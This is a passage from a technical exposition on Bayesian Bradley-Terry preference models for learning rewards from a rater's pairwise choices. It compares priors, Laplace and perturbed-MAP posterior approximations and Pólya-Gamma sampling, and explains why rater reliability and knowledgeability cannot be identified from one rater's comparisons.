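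The Laplace prior shrinks the weight to zero when the evidence is weak, but shrinks it less than a normal prior with the same variance when the evidence is strong. The last two rows are almost the same because the logistic prior has a variance of about 3.3. Phelan and Whelan make this comparison in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (2017). The two estimates diverge when the evidence is overwhelming, because the logistic penalty grows only like |w| for large weights. After 2,000 unanimous choices, the logistic prior gives a weight of 7.6 and the normal prior gives 6.9.

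The MAP estimate depends on which variable we use to write the posterior density. With a uniform prior on the probability p, the posterior density of p peaks at 15/20, or 75%. The same posterior written as a density over w peaks at 0.98, which corresponds to 73%. The prior and the data are the same in both cases, but changing variables stretches some regions and compresses others, which moves the peak, as *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* warns. For the same reason, a prior that is flat in w is far from neutral. Nearly all of its mass lies on very large weights, which correspond to near-certain choices.

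### How statisticians choose between them

Whelan judges priors by four requirements for a fair rating system for sports teams. Swapping two teams shouldn't change the prior, and neither should swapping the definitions of winning and losing. The prior's total probability should be finite, and adding a team that plays no games shouldn't change the beliefs about the others. The flat prior has infinite total probability. The Jeffreys prior, derived from the Fisher information, violates the last requirement. With two teams, it gives a win followed by a loss a probability of 0.125, but adding a third team that plays no games lowers this to 0.108. Davidson and Solomon's conjugate family also violates the last requirement when restricted to priors that meet the other three. Independent normal or logistic priors on the logarithms of the teams' strengths meet all four requirements.

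A prior on feature weights passes the last test because adding an option to the catalogue doesn't add a weight. It treats winning and losing alike only if μ0 = 0, and it treats options unequally because the prior variance of an option's reward grows with the squared length of its feature vector. Fairness between teams is a good reason to avoid informative priors in sport, but a developer who knows that accurate medical advice is better than inaccurate advice has no such reason to leave that knowledge out of the prior.

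Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, use a gamma prior on the strengths themselves. This makes the MAP estimate easy to compute by repeating a simple update for each item,

new strength = (a − 1 + wins) / (b + Σⱼ nⱼ / (own strength + strength of j)),

where nⱼ is the number of comparisons with item j, and the right-hand side uses the current strengths. The parameter a works like a − 1 extra wins, b only sets the overall scale, and a = 1 with b = 0 gives maximum likelihood. The convenience has a price. Rescaled to sum to one, these strengths follow a Dirichlet distribution, which Whelan shows treats winning and losing differently when there are three or more teams. Asking raters which answer is worse, instead of which is better, could then change more than the sign of the estimates.

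Caron and Doucet's experiments show that a prior can matter a lot when data are scarce. They fitted an extension of Bradley–Terry for full rankings to the 2002 NASCAR season, in which 87 drivers took part in 36 races, some of them in only one. Four drivers came last in every race they entered, so they had no finite maximum likelihood estimates, and an earlier analysis had removed them. P. Jones entered one race and came fourth. Maximum likelihood gave him a log-skill of 2.74, far above the 0.67 of M. Martin, who drove in all 36 races. With the gamma prior, the posterior means (not MAP estimates) were 0.11 for Jones and 0.79 for Martin. Caron and Doucet also fitted 95 months of chess results from a dataset of 8,631 players and predicted the next five months. Penalising the ratings improved the predictions, and averaging over the posterior improved them further. Features reduce the problem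 of scarce data by sharing information between options, but a feature that varies in only a few pairs still has little data to determine its weight.

### What a prior on weights implies about choices

It is hard to judge whether N(0, 1) is a sensible prior for a weight. It's easier to judge what it implies about choices. For a pair with feature difference x, the log-odds β x·w have a normal prior with mean β x·μ0 and variance

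β² xᵀ(Σ0 + I/λ²)x.

Dividing this by p(1 − p) gives the density of the choice probability p, as in Whelan's change of variables. The division raises the density near 0 and 1. If μ0 = 0, the density has a single peak at p = 1/2 when the variance of the log-odds is at most 2. Above that, it has two peaks, which move towards 0 and 1 as the variance grows.

With a single feature and a perfectly knowledgeable rater, β and the feature difference affect the result only through their product. The next table uses the same N(0, 1) prior and 15 out of 20 choices throughout.

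| β × feature difference | Prior chance that choices split more unevenly than 9 to 1 | Fitted probability of the higher option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 51% |
| 0.3 | almost 0 | 58% |
| 1 | 3% | 71% |
| 3 | 46% | 74% |
| 10 | 83% | 75% |

In the first row, the prior puts so much weight on choices being close to coin flips that a result of 15 out of 20 barely shifts the estimate. In the last row, the prior has practically no effect on the fit. Recording polish on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 moves a developer down two rows, as does changing the assumed β from 1 to 10, even though the developer has learned nothing about raters.

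The number of features also affects how certain choices are under the prior. If a hundred features each differ by one unit, the variance of the log-odds under independent N(0, 1) weights is 100β², so at β = 1 most choices are nearly certain. The effect of λ also depends on the units, because λ gives the rater's error the same variance in every weight. An error of 1 in the weight on polish is moderate if polish runs from 0 to 1, but very large if it runs from 0 to 100.

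In this model, a rater who knows little about the subject (low knowledgeability, λ) has strong and mostly arbitrary opinions. With λ = 0.1, β = 1 and a feature difference of 1, the log-odds have a variance of 101, so the model again gives an 83% chance of a split more uneven than 9 to 1. Someone who knows little and so has no particular preference would have weights near zero, which a small λ makes unlikely.

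One remedy is to rescale the features so that a typical pair differs by about one unit in each, and then choose Σ0 so that the log-odds for a typical pair have a variance of around 3, which makes the prior on p roughly flat. Another is to put the prior directly on choice probabilities, for example by adding two opposite fictitious comparisons for each feature. In the one-feature example, the fitted probability is then 73% whatever β is. This second remedy is attractive when the only data are comparisons, because comparisons determine only the product of β and w, and a prior on w alone depends on an arbitrary unit of reward. When there are also numerical scores, the unit is no longer arbitrary. A prior on θ can then use knowledge about the size of rewards, and it is right to expect more one-sided choices from a more deliberate rater.

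## How is a whole posterior obtained from a fitted point?

If a rater with β = 1 and perfect knowledge prefers the higher option in 15 of 20 pairs, the MAP estimate of the weight is 0.88. If she does so in 15,000 of 20,000 pairs, it is 1.10. The second estimate is far more secure, but we can't tell that from the two numbers alone. We also can't tell from the estimate of 0.49, for a rater with λ = 1, how likely the true weight is to be negative.

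The MAP estimate gives only the peak of the posterior, and there are three common ways to recover the rest. The first fits a normal distribution at that peak, the second refits the model many times under random changes, and the third samples from the exact posterior. We take β and λ as known throughout.

### A normal distribution at the peak

The Laplace approximation replaces the loss near its minimum with a parabola. Let ŵ be the MAP estimate of the rater's weights. The slope of the loss is zero there, so to second order

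J(w) ≈ J(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀ G (w − ŵ),

where G is the curvature at ŵ. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−J), and the exponential of minus a parabola is a normal density with mean ŵ and covariance G⁻¹. A steep valley gives a narrow posterior, and a shallow one gives a wide posterior.

Eliminating θ left a penalised logistic regression for w, so its curvature has one part from the clicks and one from the prior:

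G = β² Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙxₙᵀ + (Σ0 + I/λ²)⁻¹.

The Stanford course slides use the same formula, with a standard normal prior and no separate rater error, to draw samples for Thompson sampling.

We want the spread of θ, not of w. Given w, θ is exactly normal, with mean μ0 + K(w − μ0) and covariance (λ²I + Σ0⁻¹)⁻¹, where K = Σ0(Σ0 + I/λ²)⁻¹ is the shrinkage matrix from the MAP calculation. The total covariance adds the uncertainty that remains when w is known to the uncertainty passed on from w:

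Cov(θ) ≈ (λ²I + Σ0⁻¹)⁻¹ + K G⁻¹ Kᵀ.

Inverting the curvature of the joint loss in θ and w gives the same result.

Take the example with 15 choices out of 20 and a N(0, 1) prior on θ. If the rater is perfectly knowledgeable, the first term of the variance is zero and K is 1. The curvature is 4.1 from the clicks plus 1 from the prior, so the standard deviation is 1/√5.1 = 0.44. With λ = 1, G is 4.0 + 0.5 = 4.5 and K is ½. The variance of θ is then 0.5 + 0.25/4.5 = 0.56, and its standard deviation is 0.75.

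These figures affect how sure a developer can be that the true weight is positive. For the same clicks, the approximate posterior gives a 98% chance with perfect knowledge and a 74% chance with λ = 1.

### The part that more clicks can't remove

More comparisons increase G, so the second term in Cov(θ) shrinks towards zero in every direction that the pairs cover. The first term does not depend on the clicks, so no number of comparisons from one rater can reduce the uncertainty below it. The table shows the standard deviation of θ when the rater prefers the higher option 75% of the time.

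| λ | 20 comparisons | 200 comparisons | 2,000 comparisons | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

For λ = 1, going from 20 comparisons to 2,000 lowers the standard deviation by only 0.04. Even with unlimited comparisons, the chance that the true weight is positive would stop at 78%. With a more deliberate rater, the standard deviation approaches its lower limit after fewer comparisons, but that limit does not depend on β.

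The floor matters most for the rater who overvalues polish. With a standard normal prior on each weight and λ = 1, her endless comparisons led to an estimate of (0.25, 1), which wrongly ranks the polished answer B above the accurate answer A by 0.475. But the floor gives this gap a standard deviation of 0.55, so the posterior still leaves a 19% chance that A is better. If we had trusted her more and assumed λ = 100, the estimated gap would be more than a hundred standard deviations from zero, still in the wrong direction, and the posterior would be almost certain that B is better.

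In a direction that no pair covers, the clicks add no curvature, so the formula gives the prior variance of θ unchanged. We need information from outside this rater's clicks to get below the floor in the other directions. A numerical score with noise variance 1 for an option with features a adds aaᵀ to Σ0⁻¹. In the one-feature example with λ = 1, a single score for an option with feature value 1 lowers the floor from 0.71 to 0.58.

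The floor of 0.71 is only as accurate as the assumed λ, because it follows from setting λ = 1 and the prior variance to 1.

### Refitting under random changes

Perturbed MAP sampling gets its spread from repeated optimisation. Agnihotri and colleagues use it in their bandit algorithm, which needs one approximate posterior sample per round. With the misprints discussed below corrected, the method for the preference data works as follows:

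1. For each comparison, draw a weight cₙ that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. They use q = 0.5, so each refit drops about half of the comparisons.
2. Draw a random shift u from Normal(0, Σ0) for the prior mean, and a random shift e from Normal(0, I/λ²) for the link between θ and w.
3. Minimise the perturbed loss

   Σₙ cₙ log(1 + exp(−β xₙ·w)) + (λ²/2)‖θ − w + e‖² + ½(θ − μ0 − u)ᵀ Σ0⁻¹ (θ − μ0 − u).

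4. Keep the resulting θ as one sample, and start again with new draws for the next.

When numerical scores are available, the method also adds an independent N(0, 1) draw to each score.

With linear rewards and normal noise, the minimizer of a randomly perturbed loss is an exact posterior sample. Suppose that θ has a N(0, 1) prior and that we observe one score of 2 for an option with feature value 1, with noise variance 1. The posterior is normal with mean 1 and variance ½. The perturbed loss is ½(2 + ζ − θ)² + ½(θ − u)², where ζ and u are independent standard normal draws. Its minimizer is θ = (2 + ζ + u)/2, which is also normal with mean 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = ½.

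The same cancellation works for any quadratic loss with curvature P. The random changes must shift the gradient by a normal amount whose covariance is also P. The minimum then moves by P⁻¹ times this shift, so its covariance is P⁻¹PP⁻¹ = P⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance.

The two prior terms are quadratic, so their random shifts satisfy this condition exactly. Given w, the shifts also reproduce the floor exactly. Dropping comparisons at random without the shifts would give θ a standard deviation of about 0.2 instead of 0.75 in the example with λ = 1, and it would go to zero as comparisons accumulated.

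The random shifts u also matter for weights that the comparisons never test. If no pair differs in accuracy and the weights have independent priors, the shifts give the weight on accuracy its full prior spread. *Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap for Scalable Bayes* instead multiplies the whole prior penalty by a random number in each refit, a method that *Generative Bayesian Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) writes out. This multiplication leaves the penalty's minimum at the prior mean, so every refit would return the same weight on accuracy, as if we knew it perfectly. *Generative Bayesian Hyperparameter Tuning* describes the match between the randomly weighted fits and the posterior as a conjecture.

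### How many comparisons should each refit keep?

Each click records a choice between two options, not a score, so we can't add normal noise to it. Dropping comparisons at random also adds noise to the gradient, but the amount depends on q.

Let gₙ = −β(1 − pₙ)xₙ be the contribution of comparison n to the gradient. With plenty of data, we can ignore the prior and expand around the unperturbed estimate, where the contributions sum to zero. Each weight cₙ has mean q and variance q(1 − q), so the random gradient has covariance q(1 − q) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ. The curvature of the thinned loss is about qH, where H is the curvature of the full pairwise loss. The estimate moves by the inverse curvature times the gradient, which gives

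Cov(w) ≈ [(1 − q)/q] H⁻¹ (Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ) H⁻¹.

If the choice model is correct, the middle matrix is close to H in large samples. The expected square of the residual 1 − pₙ is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p), the same factor as in the curvature. In the running example without a prior, the squared contributions sum to 15 × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75² = 3.75, which is the curvature at that estimate. The covariance therefore reduces to [(1 − q)/q] H⁻¹, while the correct covariance is H⁻¹.

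| Share of comparisons kept, q | Variance relative to the right value | Standard deviation relative to the right value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Keeping half of the comparisons, as in the bandit paper, is thus the only choice that gives the posterior samples the right spread when there are many comparisons. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri and colleagues keep offline comparisons with probability 0.6 and online ones with probability 0.75, values they chose to maximise performance, according to a footnote. That is a legitimate way to tune an algorithm, since narrower samples mean less exploration, but it makes the samples too concentrated to measure uncertainty about the reward.

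*General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, 2017) revisits a method that Newton and Raftery published in 1994. The method gives each observation a random positive weight instead of keeping or dropping it. The weights average 1 and have a variance close to 1, so the factor in front of the general formula is again 1. In large samples, the distribution of the fits matches the posterior to first order if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the fits have the sandwich covariance H⁻¹(Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ)H⁻¹, which generally differs from the posterior's.

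The difference could be an advantage if, for example, the rater's care varies from pair to pair in a way that the logistic model misses. Lyddon and colleagues cite Müller, who showed that the sandwich covariance can lead to better decisions than the posterior of a wrong model. But their version has no prior, so on its own it can't represent the gap between w and θ, which reweighting the clicks can't reveal.

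### Misprints in the perturbed loss

Anyone who implements the method from the bandit paper should check three details in its formulas.

The first is a sign error in the perturbed loss of Agnihotri and colleagues. The sign is ambiguous in their lemma, but the loss has a plus sign before the logarithm, inside a bracket with a minus sign in front, which is wrong. With the printed sign, raising the reward of either option, even the one the rater rejected, lowers the loss. The loss would also not be convex in general, although the paper describes it as convex. The 2026 paper prints the correct sign.

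The second is the random shift in the link between θ and w. The paper draws this shift from a normal distribution centred on μ0, but the distribution should be centred on zero, because w equals θ on average in the model.

The third concerns the prior on θ, whose mean the paper counts twice. It draws θ′ from a normal distribution around μ0 and then penalises the distance of θ from μ0 + θ′. With μ0 = (2, 0), the samples of θ before any data would centre on (4, 0) and those of w on (6, 0).

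Agnihotri and colleagues repeat both centring errors in the 2026 paper. The errors are harmless when μ0 = 0, and drawing both shifts around zero corrects them.

### Sampling from the exact posterior

The logistic function stands in the way of an exact calculation because its logarithm is not quadratic. Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, found a way around this by adding one hidden random variable per observation. For a single comparison with log-odds z = β x·w, their identity is

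σ(z) = ½ e^(z/2) ∫ exp(−ωz²/2) p(ω) dω,

where the integral runs over positive ω and p is the density of a Pólya–Gamma distribution, written PG(1, 0). A variable with this distribution is an infinite weighted sum of independent gamma variables. We never have to evaluate the integral. If we knew ω, the comparison would contribute z/2 − ωz²/2 to the log posterior, which is quadratic in w. A normal prior would then give a normal posterior.

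We don't know ω, but given w it also has a Pólya–Gamma distribution, PG(1, z). The sampler therefore alternates between the two:

1. Given the current w, draw ωₙ from PG(1, β xₙ·w) for every comparison.
2. Given these ωₙ, draw w from a normal distribution with covariance V = (β² Σₙ ωₙxₙxₙᵀ + (Σ0 + I/λ²)⁻¹)⁻¹ and mean V(½β Σₙ xₙ + (Σ0 + I/λ²)⁻¹μ0).
3. Given w, draw θ from its normal distribution with mean μ0 + K(w − μ0) and covariance (λ²I + Σ0⁻¹)⁻¹.

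The third step, added for a rater with imperfect knowledge, can come last because the first two steps don't use θ.

The sum ½β Σₙ xₙ in the mean is the same count of net votes that determines the fit for small β. The hidden variables ω limit how far the votes can move w. In the running example with perfect knowledge, this sum is 5. Starting from w = 0, each ω averages ¼, so the total precision is about 20 × ¼ + 1 = 6. The first draw of w therefore comes from a distribution with a mean of about 0.83 and a standard deviation of about 0.41, which is already close to the posterior.

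This method is exact in that the distribution of its draws converges to the true posterior rather than to a normal approximation of it. Successive draws are correlated, though, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. On the eight datasets that Polson and colleagues tested, 10,000 draws carried as much information about the median parameter as about 2,600 to 7,700 independent draws.

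Polson and colleagues generated a million of the hidden variables in 0.70 seconds on a laptop, so 10,000 rounds for a file of 200 comparisons would take about a second and a half, plus the matrix calculations. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the same identity to fit many raters at once, but they maximise the likelihood instead of sampling.

The Laplace approximation can also serve as a starting point for exact sampling. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler proposes values from the fitted normal distribution and accepts or rejects each in a way that corrects for the approximation. In tests by Polson and colleagues, the best sampler of this type produced more effective draws per second than their Pólya–Gamma sampler on five of the eight datasets, but its performance was fragile. On Australian credit data, it produced 122 effective draws per second with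 normal proposals and only 2.6 with proposals from a similar distribution with heavier tails, while the Pólya–Gamma sampler produced 300.

### Where the approximations fail

With one weight, we can integrate the exact posterior numerically and see how far off the approximations are. The table assumes a perfectly knowledgeable rater with β = 1 and gives the mean and standard deviation of the weight. The last column uses q = 0.5 and the corrected perturbed loss.

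| Choices for the higher option | Prior standard deviation | Exact | Laplace | Perturbed MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 1 | 0.91 ± 0.45 | 0.88 ± 0.44 | 0.75 ± 0.46 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 2.21 ± 0.60 | 2.13 ± 0.59 | 1.65 ± 0.47 |
| 20 of 20 | 10 | 10.3 ± 5.5 | 5.8 ± 3.8 | 6.9 ± 4.2 |

The Laplace approximation does well in the first row. Its mean is a little low because the exact posterior is slightly skewed to the right, while the normal distribution is symmetric. It also gives a 2.3% chance of a negative weight, when the exact figure is 1.8%. Polson and colleagues note that the normal approximation becomes very accurate with abundant data.

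The normal approximation fails badly in the last row. Twenty unanimous choices rule out small and negative weights but hardly distinguish a weight of 8 from one of 15, so the exact posterior rises steeply at around 3 or 4 and then falls slowly with the prior. A normal distribution centred on the peak, with its width set by the curvature there, can't match this lopsided shape. It misses most of the right-hand side and puts 6% of its probability on negative weights, where the exact posterior has about one part in a hundred million.

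The first of two problems with the perturbed fits is that weights of 0 and 1 average ½, so the 20 comparisons count as only ten and the prior pulls the estimate too far towards zero. This explains the low mean in the first row. With 150 choices out of 200, the discrepancy falls to about 0.03. Weights of 0 and 2 would keep the same relative variance and give the comparisons their full weight.

The other problem is that dropping comparisons can't create disagreement that isn't in the data. When all 20 choices agree, the choices kept in every refit also agree, and the random gradient varies much less than it should, given the curvature. Weights of 0 and 2 would bring the mean in the second row back to about 2.1, but the standard deviation would fall to about 0.4, when it should be 0.60. Dropping comparisons can also remove all the disagreement from mixed data. When 15 of the 20 choices agree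 and q = 0.5, one refit in 32 drops all five contradictions, so without a prior its estimate would be infinite. Newton and Raftery's positive weights avoid this because every contradiction keeps some influence.

Agnihotri and colleagues' default experiment has 20 comparisons, four features and β = 10, so each refit has about ten comparisons from a very deliberate rater. The large-sample argument for q = 0.5 offers little reassurance in this setting. They acknowledge that their approximation is hard to analyse theoretically and rely on its experimental performance instead.

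The Pólya–Gamma sampler gets the right answer in all three rows, but one-sided data slow it down. The correlation between successive draws of w rises from about 0.1 in the first row to about 0.97 in the last, because each step in the last row moves w by about 1 while the posterior has a standard deviation of 5.5. Ten thousand draws in that row are equivalent to only about 200 independent ones.

With a few hundred comparisons and a modest number of features, the exact sampler is fast enough that there is little reason to accept the errors of the other two methods. The Laplace approximation needs only one fit and one matrix inversion, so it suits programs that must update the posterior after every click. Perturbed MAP sampling needs a complete refit for each sample, but the refits are independent and can run in parallel. It also doesn't need the curvature matrix, which has d² entries for d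 features, so this advantage grows with the number of features.

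## Can one rater's reliability be learned from the same comparisons?

The MAP loss and all the ways of recovering a posterior from it took β and λ as known. In practice a developer knows neither, and the obvious idea is to treat them as two more unknowns and fit them to the same clicks. With a single rater this mostly fails, because the likelihood contains β only in the product βw:

σ(β x·w) = σ(2β x·(w/2)).

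Doubling β and halving w leaves the probability of every click unchanged. Shejole and colleagues state more generally that multiplying all rewards by a constant and dividing the worker's competence by the same constant doesn't change the likelihood.

A rater with weights (2, 1) and β = 1 and a rater with weights (0.2, 0.1) and β = 10 both prefer medical answer A to B 60% of the time. The first sees a gap ten times as wide between the answers but chooses less carefully. Showing them the same pair twice doesn't distinguish them, because each repeats the earlier answer with probability 52%. A consistency check measures β times the perceived gap, so it can't distinguish a careless rater from one who finds the options nearly equal.

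The comparisons do determine the product, v = βw. Its direction gives the relative weights of accuracy and polish in the rater's judgment, and its length says how one-sided the choices are. (Shejole and colleagues also allow negative competence, for workers who answer backwards. With one such worker even the direction is lost, because −β and −w fit as well as β and w.)

### Fitting everything at once

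Suppose the developer puts a flat prior on β, centres the prior on the weights at zero, and minimises the MAP loss over β as well. With θ eliminated and w written as v/β, the loss is

J(v, β) = Σₙ log(1 + exp(−xₙ·v)) + vᵀ(Σ0 + I/λ²)⁻¹v / (2β²).

The first term doesn't involve β, and the second shrinks towards zero as β grows. So the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as β goes to infinity and w goes to zero, with their product held near the value that fits the clicks best. The table shows this for the running example, in which a perfectly knowledgeable rater prefers the higher option in 15 of 20 pairs and the weight has a N(0, 1) prior.

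| β | Estimate of w | β × estimate | Pairwise loss | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 11.343 | 0.384 | 11.727 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 11.256 | 0.133 | 11.389 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 11.247 | 0.006 | 11.253 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 11.247 | 0.000 | 11.247 |

The fit therefore favours an infinitely reliable rater with almost no preference between options, even though she contradicted herself a quarter of the time. It also stops the prior from limiting v, so 20 unanimous choices would again send v to infinity.

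A common approach is to alternate between fitting w for the current β and fitting β for the current w. In the running example, β goes from 1 to 1.25, 1.46 and 1.64, and after a hundred rounds it is only about 7 and still rising. The final estimate therefore depends on when the program stopped, which a programmer might not notice.

A nonzero prior mean μ0 stops w from shrinking toward zero, but the estimate of β is then determined by the choice of μ0. The loss is lowest at w = 1 and β = 1.10 when μ0 = 1, and at w = 0.1 and β = 11 when μ0 = 0.1.

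Agnihotri and colleagues keep β out of the joint fit because including it makes the loss non-convex. They are right about this, since the settings β = 0.1, w = 11 and β = 11, w = 0.1 both give a pairwise loss of 11.2, while the point halfway between them, where βw is about 31, gives a loss of about 154. But a better optimiser wouldn't fix the joint fit, because the loss has no minimum at finite parameter values.

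### The same failure for λ

Knowledgeability fails in a similar way, through a constant that the MAP loss left out. The full negative logarithm of the density of w given θ is, apart from a number that depends only on d,

(λ²/2)‖θ − w‖² − d log λ.

The second term can be dropped when λ is fixed. When λ is also being estimated, this term lowers the loss as λ grows, and only the squared distance between θ and w counteracts it. If the fit sets θ = w, that distance is zero, and every tenfold increase in λ lowers the loss by 2.3d, whatever the rater clicked. With four features the reduction is 9.2, which is more than many datasets could ever offset. The fit therefore treats the rater as perfectly informed and uses the polish lover's weights as the estimate of the true ones.

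Estimating λ without restoring the normalising term gives the opposite result. Nothing then offsets the squared distance, so the loss is lowest at λ = 0, where the rater's clicks carry no information about θ and its estimate stays at the prior mean. In their 2026 paper on trajectories, Agnihotri and colleagues write out the normalising term in a proof, but with the wrong sign, and then drop it from the final loss. The error is harmless there because λ is fixed, but it would drive λ to zero if λ were estimated.

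### Averaging over the weights

A joint MAP fit maximizes the posterior density, and the maximum can be a very narrow spike. Even the direction of the collapse depends on the choice of parameters. Writing the same posterior in terms of β and v, instead of β and w, adds d log β to the loss, which then falls without limit as β and v both go to zero.

Integration avoids this. The marginal likelihood, or evidence, of a value of β is the probability of the clicks averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

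p(D | β) = ∫ p(D | βw) Normal(w; 0, Σ0 + I/λ²) dw.

When β is large, most weights imply nearly certain choices. The ones that make a 15 to 5 split plausible lie in a small region around zero, whose width in each dimension is proportional to 1/β. The evidence therefore falls off as β^(−d). For the running example, numerical integration gives these values relative to the peak:

| β | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
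|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative evidence | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The evidence peaks near β = 1, whereas joint fitting sent β to infinity. This works only on noisy data. If the rater had preferred the higher option all 20 times, the evidence would keep rising with β towards ½, the prior probability that the weight is positive, because no choice would count against a perfectly reliable rater.

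Even on noisy data, the peak is weaker evidence about the rater than it seems, because its location depends on the prior. The evidence is highest where the prior spread of βw matches the value inferred from the clicks, a little over 1. With a prior standard deviation of 2 for the weight, the peak would move to β = 0.5. More features would sharpen the peak, since each weight provides another sample of the spread. If the comparisons determined v exactly, 200 features with independent priors of equal variance would determine β to within about 5%, but its units would still depend on the prior variance the developer chose.

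The evidence can't separate β from λ either. With μ0 = 0 and a prior variance of s² for every weight, v has a normal prior with variance

β²(s² + 1/λ²)

in each dimension, and the clicks depend on nothing else. For s = 1, a rater with β = 1 and λ = 1 produces exactly the same distribution of datasets as a perfectly knowledgeable rater with β = 1.41. One has half-wrong opinions and the other is merely more careful, and no number of comparisons can tell them apart. The conclusions about θ differ a great deal, though. From the 15 choices out of 20, the Laplace approximation gives θ = 0.49 ± 0.75 for the first rater and 0.69 ± 0.33 for the second, so the chance that the true weight is positive is 74% in one case and 98% in the other.

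Hao and colleagues call λ "not quite 'estimable'" for a related reason. Even someone who knew both θ and w would have only one pair of them, so the variance of the estimate could be infinite. The natural estimate in that case, √d/‖w − θ‖, has infinite variance with one or two features and finite variance with three or more. With 200 features it would be accurate to about 5%, provided that the rater's errors are independent and equally large in every weight. The bigger obstacle is that θ is unknown, since it is what the method is meant to find.

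### Putting a prior on β

A developer who knows something about how careful raters usually are can express it as a prior on β. Vague priors are risky. With one feature and a flat prior on β, the posterior has infinite total probability because its tail falls only as 1/β. A prior that is flat in log β also gives an infinite total, for any number of features, but because of values near β = 0. There the rater chooses at random, and the probability of the observed choices is small but not zero.

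A proper prior fixes both problems. Suppose log β has a standard normal distribution, so the developer's median guess for β is 1 and values between about 0.4 and 2.7 are unsurprising. A joint MAP fit now has a minimum, but its location depends on whether the density is written over β or log β. In the running example, the fit over log β gives β = 1.52 and w = 0.65, while the fit over β gives β = 0.89 and w = 0.94. These estimates differ only because the change of variable moves the peak of the density, as it did for a prior on the choice probability.

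Shejole and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on competence and a mild squared penalty on the rewards to prevent degenerate scaling. On their own, two such penalties act like an absolute penalty on the product v = βw, as a Laplace prior would, because for a fixed v the sum β²/2 + w²/2 is smallest when β = w, where it equals |v|. With 15 of 20 choices for one option, the fit gives β = w = 0.92, and the split is even only because the penalties are equal. With 11 of 20, the fit sets both to exactly zero.

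It is safer to integrate over w and report the posterior median of β, which doesn't depend on the choice between β and log β. In the running example, the median stays at about 1.0, the prior guess. The standard deviation of log β falls from 1 to 0.77 after 20 comparisons. With unlimited comparisons from the same rater and the same 75% split, it would level off at about 0.59, which leaves β uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 either way. The uncertainty in θ also levels off above zero.

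### Fixing the scale by convention

Another remedy is to fix the length of w and let β determine the overall scale. In the one-feature example, this gives w = 1 and β = 1.10. Shejole and colleagues do the same with rewards. After each round of fitting, they centre the rewards, rescale them to a root-mean-square of 1, and adjust the workers' competence to compensate.

Fixing the scale this way assumes nothing false, since the scale was arbitrary, but it changes what β means. β now measures how one-sided the rater's choices are for options as varied as those in the dataset. If the next batch of answers is half as varied in quality, the same rater working with the same care gets half the β. A developer who wants to know whether the rater is getting tired would have to compare her β on the same options, or on options with the same spread of rewards.

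### Questions with known answers

According to Shejole and colleagues, many crowdsourcing platforms measure competence with a gold-standard dataset by default, though often no such set exists and asking the extra questions is costly. To estimate β, one needs to know which option is better and by how much. If the true gap is 0.4, as between A and B, and a rater with the correct weights gets 45 of 50 such questions right, the estimate of β is ln 9 / 0.4 = 5.5, with a standard error of about 1.2.

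Easy questions are good for catching people who click at random but poor for measuring β. In the FaceAge dataset, which Shejole and colleagues use as a benchmark, workers judge which of two faces is older, and its creators removed spammers by their performance on pairs with large age gaps. A rater for whom β times the gap is 4 has a 70% chance of answering 20 such questions correctly, and a rater with twice the β has a 99% chance, so both usually get a perfect score.

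Questions with known answers test w as well as β. The rater who overvalues polish would get almost every question like A against B wrong, and no positive β explains that. If someone is consistently wrong when questions are repeated, their weights must be wrong. This is the only check so far that can distinguish her from the careless expert, because the known answers don't depend on her own choices.

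### Numerical scores

Scores fix the scale directly because they depend on θ, not on the product βw. Suppose the scores give a weight of 0.55 in the running example and the rater is perfectly knowledgeable. The clicks suggest that βw is 1.10, so β is 2.

When the rater's knowledge is imperfect, the scores constrain β less tightly. They determine θ, but β multiplies w, and λ sets how closely w is tied to θ. The joint fit now has a proper minimum at w = θ, where β = 2. But letting β go to infinity and w to zero, with θ held at 0.55, raises the loss by only λ² × 0.55²/2. This increase is 15 for λ = 10 but 0.15 for λ = 1, which is too small to rule out very large values of β.

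### Two estimators from the literature

Hao and colleagues propose two ways to estimate β before running their algorithm, and the two papers by Agnihotri and colleagues adopt both.

One way to estimate β is by maximum likelihood. Hao and colleagues first estimate the weights w from the rewards in their dataset by regularised least squares. They then substitute this estimate for w in the choice probabilities and find the β that makes the expert's choices most probable. The rewards fix the scale of w, so rescaling w can no longer offset a change in β.

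But the least-squares step estimates θ, and using it in place of w assumes a well-informed expert. Someone with the polish lover's weights, choosing between A and B, would pick B nearly every time. Under the true weights A is better, so the most probable non-negative β is zero, and the method would report a rater with β = 10 as choosing at random. Regularisation causes a smaller error in the other direction, because it shrinks the estimated weights and β has to grow to compensate. A very deliberate expert also keeps choosing the same few actions, which leaves the rewards of the others unobserved. Hao and colleagues attribute the method's poor performance at large β to this imbalance.

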